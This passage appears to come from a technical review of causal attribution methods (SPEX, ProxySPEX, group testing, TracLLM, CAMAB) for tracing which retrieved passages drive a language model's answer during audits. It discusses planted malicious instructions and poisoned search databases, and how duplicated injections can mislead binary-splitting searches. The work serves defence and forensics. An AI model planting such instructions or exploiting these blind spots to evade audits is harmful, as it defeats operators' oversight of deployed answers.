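This assumption has some theoretical support. Ren and colleagues proved that interactions are sparse when three conditions hold together, which *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates. Very large combinations must have no effect, the model's average confidence must rise as fewer units are masked, and its confidence must stay fairly stable under masking. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) illustrates the sparsity by ranking interaction strengths in open models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 20 prompts for each of twelve model-dataset pairs.

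This theory concerns a different expansion, in which each term contributes only when all the units in its set are present. A term for $d$ units spreads over $2^d$ Fourier coefficients of equal size, which makes four for a pair and 1,024 for ten units. So sparsity in one expansion carries over to the other only if the combinations are small. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier version because small measurement errors stay small in the coefficients. Errors can grow in the other expansion, which is why an earlier algorithm based on it failed in practice.

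One could give the LASSO a column for every parity instead of every passage, and this needs few passes. If three passages are all needed together, seven coefficients besides $F(\emptyset)$ are nonzero, and there are 1,333,500 candidate parities of up to three passages. Wainwright's formula then gives 206 passes, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't cover such columns. The obstacle is the size of the regression, which has 1.3 million columns for sets of up to three passages and over 2.5 billion for sets of five. Kang and colleagues recommend fitting the LASSO directly when $n$ and $d$ are small enough. For larger problems, SPEX avoids this regression but uses far more passes.

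### SPEX step by step

SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement adds up many coefficients in a pattern that it can later undo. Suppose there are three passages, and the answer needs passages 1 and 2 while passage 3 is irrelevant. SPEX picks two patterns at random, say 101 and 011, and uses only the masks that they generate: 000, 101, 011 and 110. The last mask keeps the passages that exactly one of the two patterns keeps. The measured values are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

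Four measurements cannot determine eight coefficients, but they do determine four sums of two. The sets {3} and {1,2} both overlap each pattern in an odd number of units, so their parities agree on all four masks and only their sum is visible:

$$F(\{3\})+F(\{1,2\})=\tfrac14\,[f(000)-f(101)-f(011)+f(110)]=\tfrac14$$

Engineers call this merging *aliasing*. Each sum is like a bin that holds several coefficients. If the spectrum is sparse, many bins hold only one large coefficient, and the sum then gives that coefficient's approximate size but not the set it belongs to.

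To find that out, we flip the third digit of every mask, which gives 001, 100, 010 and 111. This *shift* reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains passage 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The measured values are again 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the sum is still ¼. The large coefficient therefore doesn't involve passage 3 and must belong to {1,2}. This example uses all eight possible masks, so it saves no tests. With 200 passages, SPEX uses eight random patterns, which generate 256 masks and therefore 256 bins.

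Finding which passages belong to the set would take 200 shifts if passages were shifted one at a time. An error-correcting code reduces this to 40. Such codes add check digits to a message so that a receiver can repair a few wrong digits. SPEX uses a BCH code, a standard type, to choose groups of passages, and each shift flips a whole group. The sign of the sum then shows whether the unknown set contains an odd or even number of passages from that group. If the set is small, a standard decoding algorithm can identify it from 40 such results without searching through the possible sets.

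Some answers will be wrong, because smaller coefficients in the same bin can give a sum the wrong sign. The basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of passages in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. With 40 signs, this guarantee allows two wrong signs for a set of three passages, but none for a set of five. A refined version treats sums close to zero as unreliable and can sometimes correct more errors.

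Two large coefficients will sometimes share a bin, so SPEX runs the whole procedure three times with independently chosen random patterns. Suppose coefficients A and B share a bin in one grouping, but B is alone in another. SPEX decodes B where it is alone and subtracts it from the shared bin, which leaves A. Each subtraction can leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until it can decode nothing more. If 100 large coefficients fell at random into 256 bins in each grouping, about 97 would be alone in at least one of the three groupings before any subtraction.

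For 200 passages, three groupings times 256 masks times 41 versions (one unshifted and 40 shifted) comes to 31,488 passes. Kang and colleagues give the general count as about $3\times 2^b\times 5\log_2 n$, where $b$ is the number of random patterns, usually eight, and $n$ is the number of units. The count grows slowly with $n$, reaching 43,008 passes for 1,000 to 2,000 units. All the masks are fixed in advance, so an operator can run the passes in parallel.

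### What supports SPEX

The mathematics comes from signal processing, where similar algorithms have proven guarantees. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) gives an algorithm that recovers $K$ large coefficients among $N=2^n$ from on the order of $K\log_2(N/K)$ samples, assuming the large coefficients lie at random positions. Its probability of success approaches one as the problem grows. *SPRIGHT* (2015) proves that three groupings, each with about 0.41 bins per large coefficient, are enough in very sparse problems, given an oracle that identifies the bins holding a single large coefficient. Kang and colleagues started from the software for *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions* (2023), which extends the approach to units with more than two states.

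None of these proofs covers SPEX on a language model. Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm from this line of work failed on every problem in their paper. They changed it substantially and left the theoretical analysis for later, so the evidence for SPEX is experimental.

The tests used movie reviews (Sentiment), questions that combine several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph (DROP). The units are sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two. A small classifier rated the reviews, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model answered the questions. The table gives the average $R^2$ on random masks for some of the length groups, all with eight random patterns. "Additive" is the better of two methods that score units separately, and "exhaustive" is the best of the methods that list every combination up to a fixed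 size, where any could run.

| Dataset | Units | Coefficients SPEX found | SPEX | Additive | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | – |
| DROP | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
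| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX predicts better than the additive methods throughout, and about as well as listing every combination when that is possible. The last row, with up to 127 sentences of retrieved text, is closest to the running example. There, SPEX gains ten points over an additive score but still leaves 37% of the variation unexplained after roughly 30,000 passes.

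HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest combinations contained more of the labelled sentences than those of two exhaustive methods limited to sets of three, regardless of the number of masks. In one context of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest set of three was exactly the set people had labelled.

The most convincing single example comes from a trick version of the trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so "you should not pull the lever" is true, but GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP, which scores each word separately, attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley"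 with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, whereas replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is better evidence than another $R^2$ because the replacement is a new intervention that was not used in the fit.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX reduces the number of passes by adding the assumption that if a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it should matter too. The Alice example has this structure, since $F(\{1\})$, $F(\{2\})$ and $F(\{1,2\})$ all have the same size. So does any set of passages that are all needed together.

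Butler and colleagues measure the hierarchy by taking the $k$ largest coefficients, $\mathcal F_k$, and checking for each set whether the sets with one unit fewer are also on the list:

$$\mathrm{DSR}(k)=\frac1k\sum_{T\in\mathcal F_k}\frac1{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbb 1\bigl\{T\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\bigr\}$$

DSR stands for direct subset rate, and the empty set counts as 1. For the list ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,3}, the last set counts as ½ because {3} is missing, so the rate is ⅞.

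They ran SPEX on 20 samples from each of two tasks, movie-review sentiment and matching images to captions, until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9 on each sample. The rate was above 80% for every $k$ they tried. In nearly all cases, one could also build up a listed combination one unit at a time without leaving the list. The share of combinations with *all* their subsets on the list was lower, and fell somewhat as the list grew.

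The 80% rate makes this evidence look stronger than it is. A single unit scores 1 whenever the empty set is on the list, so a list with many single units gets a high rate even if it includes few subsets of its larger combinations. SPEX supplied the spectra, and its decoder works best for small sets, so it may have missed large combinations that appear without their subsets. Both tasks used small models that classify or compare inputs rather than generate text. The support for generated answers is indirect. A method that relies on the hierarchy predicts well on HotpotQA and DROP.

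ProxySPEX draws coin-toss masks, scores them, and fits *gradient-boosted trees* as the surrogate. A decision tree predicts the value through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether passage 1 is present. Boosting adds hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm builds each tree greedily, choosing whichever question most improves the prediction at that point. In the Alice example, asking about passage 1 improves the prediction, and among the masks that keep passage 1, asking about passage 2 accounts for the remaining differences. This greedy approach only works if some part of the combination has a visible effect by itself, which the hierarchy provides.

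The trees contain too many questions for a person to read, but one can compute their Fourier coefficients exactly, working upwards from the ends of the branches. At a question about unit $i$, let $L(T)$ and $R(T)$ be the coefficients of the branches where the unit is absent and present. The coefficients of the combined tree are

$$F(T)=\frac{L(T)+R(T)}2,\qquad F(T\cup\{i\})=\frac{L(T)-R(T)}2$$

For the Alice tree, the branch without passage 1 is always 0, and the branch with passage 1 has $R(\emptyset)=½$ and $R(\{2\})=-½$. The rule then gives the coefficients ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, which match the hand calculation. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients, and about 200 are enough to predict as well as the full ensemble.

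### What the trees gain

Butler and colleagues used a budget of $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ masks per output, with $\alpha$ from 2 to 8. They took this rule of thumb from compressed sensing, and say that the bounds do not strictly apply. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the effect of new masks roughly 15% to 25% better than the LASSO. Removing the units it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO selected. On the sentiment and image tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the passes, but was only about three and five times faster, respectively, because fitting the trees also takes time.

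SPEX looks weaker in the same experiments than in its own paper. Kang and colleagues write that SPEX often beats linear surrogates even with four random patterns instead of eight, which takes 1,968 passes for 200 units. In the later experiments, SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger budgets, and it beat the LASSO at finding influential units on just one of the four datasets.

The coefficients ProxySPEX reports are exact for its trees, but the trees may not predict the model's behavior accurately. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors and adding them back. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, at both small and large budgets, and it extracts interactions from deep trees much faster. Most of that advantage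 does not depend on the correction, which can increase error when there are many units. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the correction for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of masks is far above $n^{k-1}$ for combinations of up to $k$ of $n$ units. For combinations of up to three among 200 passages, that means far more than 40,000 masks, so an operator with 200 passages would use the trees uncorrected and accept some bias.

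### Training examples and attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the other two kinds of unit. For training data, they used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small labelled training images. Earlier researchers had trained 300,000 models on random halves of these images and published the results, so Butler and colleagues did not have to retrain any models. ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicates whose joint influence is less than the sum of their separate influences, and pairs from different classes that together help define a class boundary. They show these pairs as pictures and acknowledge that their rule for picking them is a heuristic.

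The study of attention heads is closer to what an investigator of a deployed model could do. Butler and colleagues scored 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighboring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. This took about two and a half hours on one processor, and they repeated it for early, middle and late layers. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced models on 111 other questions. The heads ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, while interactions mattered more in later layers, chiefly between heads in the same layer.

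This experiment explains a model's performance on a whole set of questions, so an operator would run it once per model and topic rather than once per answer. Applying the same 5,000 masks to a single output would use 5% of the daily budget in the running example.

### When thousands of passes are worth paying

For 200 passages, the smallest budget that Butler and colleagues tested, $2n\log_2 n$, comes to 3,058 passes.

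| Method | Passes per answer | Answers covered per day |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO, with held-out masks and removal check | 48 | 2,083 |
| ProxySPEX, smallest tested budget | 3,058 | 32 |
| ProxySPEX, largest tested budget | 12,230 | 8 |
| Every pair, by removal | 20,101 | 4 |
| SPEX, eight random patterns | 31,488 | 3 |

These methods are useless for finding bad answers, since 32 random audits a day would find one about every eight and a half years. They can only help explain an answer that someone already has good reason to think is bad, and each explanation takes the place of about 64 less demanding audits.

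If the linear surrogate predicts the held-out masks badly, or if removing the top passages hardly lowers the log-probability of the answer, the separate scores from the smaller audit have missed something. For a harmful answer, it may then be reasonable to run all 3,058 passes. Coarser units reduce that number. If the 200 passages come from 20 documents, treating each document as a unit takes 173 passes at the same $\alpha$, which allows 578 audits a day. With so few units, the correction by Thies and colleagues also becomes practical. Using 20 units extrapolates from Butler and colleagues' experiments, where the smallest inputs had 60.

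Operators can often avoid testing every combination by working in two steps. If the hierarchy assumption holds, the members of an important combination also have effects of their own, so the LASSO may find them. Once an operator suspects three particular passages, eight masks are enough to show every way they combine while the other 197 stay in place. The two steps together take 56 passes. Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX was tested against this two-step method, and it gets weaker as combinations grow. When a coin toss decides whether each passage is masked, separate weights for the passages capture two thirds of the variation if two passages are needed together, but only four fifteenths if four are, and 36 passes may well miss such small effects.

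## Does it help to choose each intervention after seeing the last result?

The two-step method chooses its last eight masks based on the results of the first 36, which makes it an *adaptive design*. ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX fix all their masks in advance, so they keep testing passages that already look harmless. Choosing each mask after seeing the last result can avoid some of these wasted passes, but often fewer than one would expect, and the investigator has to wait for each result before running the next pass.

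### Searching by halves

In the 1940s the US Army screened recruits for syphilis, a rare disease, so nearly every blood test came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing many men's blood and testing the mixture, since one negative result would clear the whole group. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) surveys the theory that grew out of this idea.

The equivalent causal probe removes a group of passages and checks whether the model still supports the same answer, for example whether the answer's log-probability stays above a threshold. The theory applies if removing any one cause changes the result, whatever else is missing, and removing only passages that aren't causes never does.

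Suppose passage 137 is the only cause among 200. The investigator removes all 200 passages, and the answer disappears. Removing only passages 1 to 100 changes nothing, so the cause must be among the other 100, which need no separate test. Removing passages 101 to 150 makes the answer disappear again, which leaves 50 candidates. This procedure, called *binary splitting*, leaves one passage after eight halvings.

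To look for a second cause, the investigator permanently restores passage 137, removes the other 199 together, and starts halving again if the answer disappears. Finding three causes takes at most 28 tests, with nine for each cause and a final one to show that nothing else matters. Scoring the full context adds one pass, for a total of 29 scoring passes, compared with 201 for leave-one-out.

No method that relies on yes-or-no results can do much better, since telling apart the 1,313,400 possible sets of three passages takes at least 21 tests, as mentioned earlier ($\log_2 1{,}313{,}400\approx 20.3$). With fewer tests, the probability of naming the right set is at most

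$$\frac{2^T}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for $T$ tests, which comes to 80% for 20 tests and 5% for 16. This limit is the same for adaptive and fixed designs.

### What a fixed design gives up

Aldridge and colleagues compare designs by their *rate*, $\log_2\binom nk/T$, which is the bits of information per test. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit, so the rate cannot exceed 1. Binary splitting has a rate of 0.73 in the worst case above. The table gives the best possible rates for very large problems in which the number of causes grows as $n^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

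| Design | Certain to find the right set | Small probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed in advance | 0 | 1 up to $\alpha=0.409$, then falling towards 0 |

A rate of zero means that certainty is still possible, but the number of tests has to grow faster than $k\log(n/k)$. Known designs need on the order of $k^2\log n$. A fixed design needs more tests because it has to work for every possible set of causes. If every mask that removes a harmless passage also removes a true cause, the harmless passage looks like a cause too, and a fixed design can't add another mask to rule it out. For three causes among 200 passages, the formula for a standard random construction that prevents all such coincidences gives about 211 tests, more than the 200 needed to test every passage separately.

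If the investigator accepts a small probability of error, the unlucky sets hardly matter, and fixed random designs reach the same rate as adaptive ones up to $\alpha=0.409$. For 200 passages, that is roughly nine causes. So in the running example, the theory gives little reason to expect adaptivity to reduce the number of tests, unless the operator requires certainty.

Choosing each intervention after seeing the last result also means that nobody has to know the number of causes beforehand. Binary splitting takes at most 10 tests if there is one cause, 28 if there are three and 91 if there are ten. A fixed design has to be large enough for the hardest case the operator wants to cover. By Wainwright's formula, covering ten causes with the LASSO takes 116 passes, even for answers that turn out to have only one.

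Under this theory, removing fewer passages at a time should also help. A yes-or-no test is most informative when both results are equally likely. With three causes, that means giving each passage about a 21% chance of being removed. A coin-toss mask, which gives each passage a 50% chance, removes at least one of the three causes seven times out of eight, so its yes-or-no result provides only about 0.54 bits of information.

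### Two ways the search can go wrong

The assumption that removing any true cause changes the result fails when there are duplicates. Suppose passages 20 and 150 contain the same malicious instruction and either alone is enough to produce the result. Removing passages 1 to 100 changes nothing, because passage 150 is still there, so the search moves to passages 101 to 200. Removing passages 101 to 150 changes nothing either, because passage 20 has been restored. The search keeps moving to the later half and ends at passage 200, which is harmless.

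The investigator can reverse the test by keeping only one group and removing everything else. If each copy is enough alone, the answer appears exactly when the group contains a copy, and binary splitting works again. But the reversed test fails when the answer needs two passages from different groups. To check whether the original test gave a wrong result, the investigator can run one extra pass that removes only the passage the search identified.

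Small effects can also cause problems when they add up. In the invented example about glue on pizza, deleting the joke lowered the log-probability by 7, and deleting the passage about oven temperatures lowered it by 0.1. If a hundred harmless passages each have an effect of 0.1 and these add up, removing them together lowers the log-probability by 10, more than removing the joke does. No threshold would then work for the first halvings. If there is a single cause, it is safer to remove each half in turn and compare the two drops, because many of the small effects cancel, but this takes two passes per halving instead of one.

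### The worst case for noisy measurements

A scoring pass returns a number, so it can be compared with the measurements studied in the theory of linear measurements. Arias-Castro and colleagues study measurements that are weighted sums of the $n$ unknown effects plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The investigator may choose each measurement's weights after seeing all earlier results, but the squares of those weights can add up to at most 1.

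As mentioned earlier, a fixed random design has a mean squared error of order $(k/m)\log(n)\,\sigma^2$ for $m$ measurements. An adaptive investigator could hope to do far better by using half the measurements to find the causes and the other half to measure only those. If the search succeeded, this would reduce the error by a factor of about $n/2k$, or 33 for three causes among 200, in addition to removing the logarithm. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee such a gain. When each effect is either zero or a particular awkward size, and $k$ of them are nonzero on average, every adaptive strategy has a mean squared error above

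$$\frac17\,\frac km\,\sigma^2 .$$

In the worst case, therefore, adaptivity improves on a fixed design by about a logarithmic factor at most.

The proof takes one unit at a time and asks how well the data can show whether its effect is zero or $\mu$. That depends on how much squared weight the measurements have given the unit. All $m$ measurements together have at most $m$ to distribute, so the average unit gets $m/n$, however cleverly the investigator shares it out. The expected number of mistakes, counting both missed causes and false alarms, is then at least

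$$k\left(1-\frac{\mu}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac mn}\right).$$

If $\mu$ equals $\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$, which is $2.4\sigma$ for 36 measurements of 200 units, the investigator makes at least half as many mistakes in identifying the causes as there are causes. The estimates of the effects must be inaccurate too, because with accurate estimates the investigator could identify the causes by picking every unit with an estimate above $\mu/2$. The investigator would like to move weight to the true causes, but finding them uses up the budget.

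Larger effects are an exception because the investigator can find them early. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated one cause among 512 units with 128 measurements, half for finding the cause and half for measuring it. When the effect was weak, the error was similar to that of a fixed design. Once the effect passed a threshold, the error fell quickly to what the second half of the measurements would have given with the location known from the start. One of their search methods, a form of binary splitting, uses about half of its search measurements on the first split, where each unit's weight is smallest.

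### What changes when the measurements are masks

Masks can exceed the theorem's limit on squared weights. Under that limit, a measurement that covers more units must give each one less weight, but a mask that removes 100 passages removes each one completely. The total squared weight over $m$ masks can therefore reach $mn$ instead of $m$. Substituting $mn$ into the proof changes the lower bound on mistakes to $k\bigl(1-\mu\sqrt m/2\sigma\bigr)$. For 36 passes, this bound reaches zero when the effects are $\sigma/3$, so the theorem does not limit what adaptive masks could achieve for larger effects.

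But adaptivity also has less to improve when the probes are masks. In the theorem, the investigator gains by putting more weight on a suspected unit, whereas a mask can at most remove a passage completely. Even if the three causes were known in advance, no choice of $m$ masks could estimate any one weight with a variance below $4\sigma^2/m$, and the balanced designs described earlier reach that variance for all units at once. Knowing the causes would bring the total error to $k$ times that variance, while the LASSO's total error is about $k\ln n$ times it, up to a constant. Adaptivity could therefore again gain at most roughly a logarithmic factor. This is an inference from the two formulas for additive effects and independent noise, not a published theorem about masks.

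For a language model, $\sigma^2$ mostly represents the misfit of the linear surrogate. The theory leaves out an adaptive design's ability to avoid this misfit. Once the investigator suspects only a few passages, they can test those with every other passage in place, which requires no surrogate. The two-step method uses its last eight masks for this.

The list of permitted measurements also matters. *Constrained adaptive sensing* (Davenport, Massimino and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where every measurement must come from a fixed list, as in magnetic resonance imaging, which permits only Fourier measurements. Each Fourier measurement gives all units equal weight, so an investigator cannot concentrate on a suspected unit. Even someone who knew all $s$ causes would have a total squared error of at least $(n/m)\,s\,\sigma^2$, however large the effects, so the exception for large effects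 no longer applies.

This negative result does not carry over to masks, which also form a fixed list, because that list includes masks that remove a single passage. Davenport and colleagues also simulated signals that are sparse in a different sense, as combinations of a few wavelets. For these signals, some Fourier measurements are more informative about the true causes than others, and choosing them with knowledge of the causes reduced the error by a factor of roughly $n/s$ compared with random choice. A real investigator would first have to find the causes, so this reduction is only a potential gain.

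### TracLLM: keep the best groups and halve them

TracLLM, the search method by Wang and colleagues, resembles binary splitting but follows several groups at once and scores them instead of relying on a yes or no. The investigator chooses the number of passages to report, $K$, which is five by default. For 200 passages the search goes as follows:

1. Divide the context into halves, quarters and eighths, until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 25 passages.
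2. Score each group, for example by its Shapley value, treating the group as one unit.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve the remaining groups and return to step 2, until each of the five contains one passage.

Wang and colleagues raise the accuracy with two refinements. First, they average only the largest 20% of the contributions in each Shapley value, because many contributions are near zero when two passages are only useful together. Second, they run the search with three scoring methods (Shapley values, leave-one-out, and each group alone in the context) and give each passage its highest score of the three.

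The running example has up to six rounds, with 58 group scores in all. At 20 random orders per round, the Shapley values take up to 1,052 passes, and the other two scoring methods bring the total to about 1,170. At that rate, the daily budget would cover 85 answers. The method takes less computation than 1,170 full-length passes would, because the contexts shrink as the search discards groups. In the last round, the model reads at most ten passages. When Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long documents, TracLLM took 1.4 to 2.1 times as long as leave-one-out. On shorter contexts of 50 retrieved texts, it took 4.4 to 5.1 times as long.

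As reported earlier, TracLLM was more accurate than ContextCite when the same malicious instruction appeared five times in a long document, but this test provides little evidence about whether adaptive search helps. A fixed design that scored each passage alone in the context found the malicious passages almost as well in about 1% of the time. Of the passages it selected, 94% to 98% were malicious, the same range as for TracLLM. Each copy of the instruction was enough by itself, so testing single passages was bound to work well.

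TracLLM does better than the single-passage test on harder attacks. With only one planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages and the single-passage test found 84%. When two planted texts produced the wrong answer only together, the figures were 95% and 14%. Much of that second gap is due to TracLLM's use of Shapley values, which account for passages in combination. The best evidence that the search itself helps comes from the five-copy attack, where TracLLM was about as accurate as ordinary Shapley values from 20 random orders and took between a seventh and a fifth of the time.

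Removing the passages it named also stopped most attacks. With three planted instructions per document, the attacks succeeded in 77% to 96% of cases before the removal and in 0% to 3% afterwards. With false statements planted in a search database, success fell from between 39% and 68% to between 7% and 19%. (Models gave the same wrong answers in 5% to 17% of cases without any attack.)

Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds every cause under certain conditions. The causes must produce the output either only when all of them are present or whenever any one of them is. The value function must be 1 if the model gives exactly the original output and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values must be exact, and $K$ must be at least the number of causes. Groups that contain a cause then have positive Shapley values, and all other groups have a value of zero. Since at most $K$ groups contain causes,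 the search never discards a group that contains a cause.

Real contexts can easily break these conditions. An answer may need two facts that each appear in two passages, which fits neither case. Harmless passages have small effects, and 20 random orders give only estimates. A group that holds both a harmful passage and one that contradicts it may also score low in the first round, and the search never returns to a group it has discarded. The proof therefore does not rule out an effective attack that evades the method, although the experiments suggest that evasion is not easy.

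### CAMAB: keep what seems to help

Pan and colleagues treat the problem as a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Their method, CAMAB, assumes that effects add up and starts with a vague belief about every sentence's weight, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In each round it

1. draws one random value for each weight from the current beliefs,
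2. keeps the sentences whose drawn value is positive and removes the others,
3. scores the original answer on this context, and
4. updates the beliefs.

Drawing from the beliefs instead of using their averages is *Thompson sampling*. It makes the method try sentences that it is unsure about. In the first round every sentence has an even chance of staying, so the first mask is an ordinary coin-toss mask. Later, sentences that clearly support the answer stay nearly every time. If $x_t$ is the mask in round $t$ with an extra 1 in front for the baseline, and $y_t$ is the score, the update is

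$$B_t=B_{t-1}+\frac{x_t x_t^{\top}}{\sigma^2},\qquad g_t=g_{t-1}+\frac{y_t\,x_t}{\sigma^2},\qquad \hat w_t=B_t^{-1}g_t ,$$

where $\hat w_t$ holds the average beliefs, $B_t^{-1}$ their variances and correlations, and $\sigma^2$ is set to 0.01. The final averages are the attribution scores.

The table compares CAMAB with SHAP, which does not adapt its masks, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Each number is the drop in average log-probability per token after removing the highest-scoring sentences.

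| Model calls | CAMAB, top 1 | SHAP, top 1 | CAMAB, top 5 | SHAP, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

CAMAB's advantage over SHAP is large at 20 calls and small at 60, and at 100 calls SHAP is ahead for the top five. Pan and colleagues claim that CAMAB saves up to 30% of model calls, which fits the question-answering results, where CAMAB with 40 calls is about as good as SHAP with 60. On news summaries, the two were nearly equal at 40 and 60 calls. In a separate check on 200 questions with human labels, people had marked CAMAB's highest-scoring sentence as necessary in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP's.

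Pan and colleagues warn that CAMAB can settle on a local optimum, particularly when the scores are noisy or ambiguous, and that methods which explore more broadly may give better attributions when many calls are available. This could happen with duplicates, where two sentences each suffice for the answer. If the first few masks happen to favor one sentence, CAMAB would keep it nearly every time, so removing the other would make no difference. The other sentence's weight would stay close to zero, and the method would miss it. Pan and colleagues did not test planted duplicates.

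Thompson sampling is also poorly suited to attribution. It is designed to find contexts with high scores, so it keeps the important sentences, but measuring their importance requires removing them. This may be why CAMAB stops improving after 60 calls.

CAMAB also does not assume sparsity. With 60 calls and 200 passages, at least 141 of the 201 unknowns (or combinations of them) would depend entirely on the initial belief, so the savings may not carry over to the running example.

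### When to stop, and the price of waiting

An adaptive investigator can stop as soon as the evidence is good enough, so passes saved on easy answers can be used on others. Binary splitting can stop once removing everything except the causes found so far leaves the answer intact, because there is then nothing more to find. On a real model, this check takes one pass and is a useful test of whether the identified passages are enough to produce the answer.

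Wang and colleagues use the opposite test for attacks with more than $K$ malicious passages. They remove the passages TracLLM has flagged and, if the model still gives the same output, run TracLLM again on the rest. They repeat this until the output changes. With ten planted instructions and $K=5$, this took 2.11 runs on average. About 93% of the flagged passages were malicious, and 80% of all malicious passages were found. This rule suits duplicates because the search continues while another copy can still produce the answer.

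Stopping when the scores no longer change is less reliable. On HotpotQA, CAMAB's results were almost the same at 60 and 100 calls, but SHAP found five sentences with a larger joint effect. Checking too often also raises the risk of a false success. If a test wrongly passes 5% of the time and the investigator runs up to ten independent versions of it and stops at the first success, the chance of a false success is 40%. It is better to set aside a few masks for a final check and not look at them earlier.

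Adaptive designs also take longer. An operator can run all the masks of a fixed design at the same time, but each test in binary splitting has to wait for the previous result. Dorfman's original plan is a compromise that needs only two rounds. For three causes among 200 passages, the operator removes each of 25 groups of eight separately, then tests each passage in the groups that mattered. This takes at most 49 tests. According to Aldridge and colleagues, Dorfman's plan was the most widely used form of group testing during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because laboratory tests were slow and extra rounds would have added delay.

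| Design | Passes per answer | Rounds | Answers covered per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss masks with the LASSO | 36 | 1 | 2,777 |
| Groups of eight, then single passages | 50 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Binary splitting | 29 | 28 | 3,448 |
| TracLLM | about 1,170 | 6 | 85 |

The figures in the second and third rows include a pass on the full context and hold only under the assumptions of group testing. If a pass takes two seconds and there are enough processors, binary splitting takes 56 seconds and the LASSO design takes two. The difference hardly matters for a review of the previous day's answers, because the operator can run thousands of audits side by side, and the processors can work on one audit while another waits for a result. The delay is a serious problem only if the audit has to finish before the user sees the answer.

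### Can AI agents choose the interventions?

An operator could replace a fixed rule with an AI agent that reads the suspicious answer, forms hypotheses and decides what to remove next. No source here tests such an agent on causal probes of a language model, but two recent benchmarks measure how well agents design experiments on simulated systems.

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents failing production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, each with about 25 controls. The agents had up to 15 experiments per system to find which controls mattered and recommend settings that achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 53% of the systems. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output in one batch of measurements, and then tested them, succeeded in 51%.

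Agents failed at different points. Most open-weight models tested an effective control on its own in fewer than half of their attempts. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but only about half of their attempts included a working repair. The rest usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Agents that ran a working repair recommended it 95% of the time. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, no model succeeded in more than 6% of systems, and the script did not solve these systems either. This case is the most similar to a bad answer caused by several passages.

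Access to the full history also helped GPT-6 Astra, raising the share of systems it both repaired and explained correctly from 41% to 56%. In the standard setup, an agent sees only its last result and its own notes.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names, with a limited budget for observations and experiments. Across thirteen models, 94.5% of the errors that could be attributed came from designing the experiments rather than reading the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, received data from experiments that varied one candidate and held the others fixed, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. It did so in only 9 cases when the experiments did not hold the others fixed.

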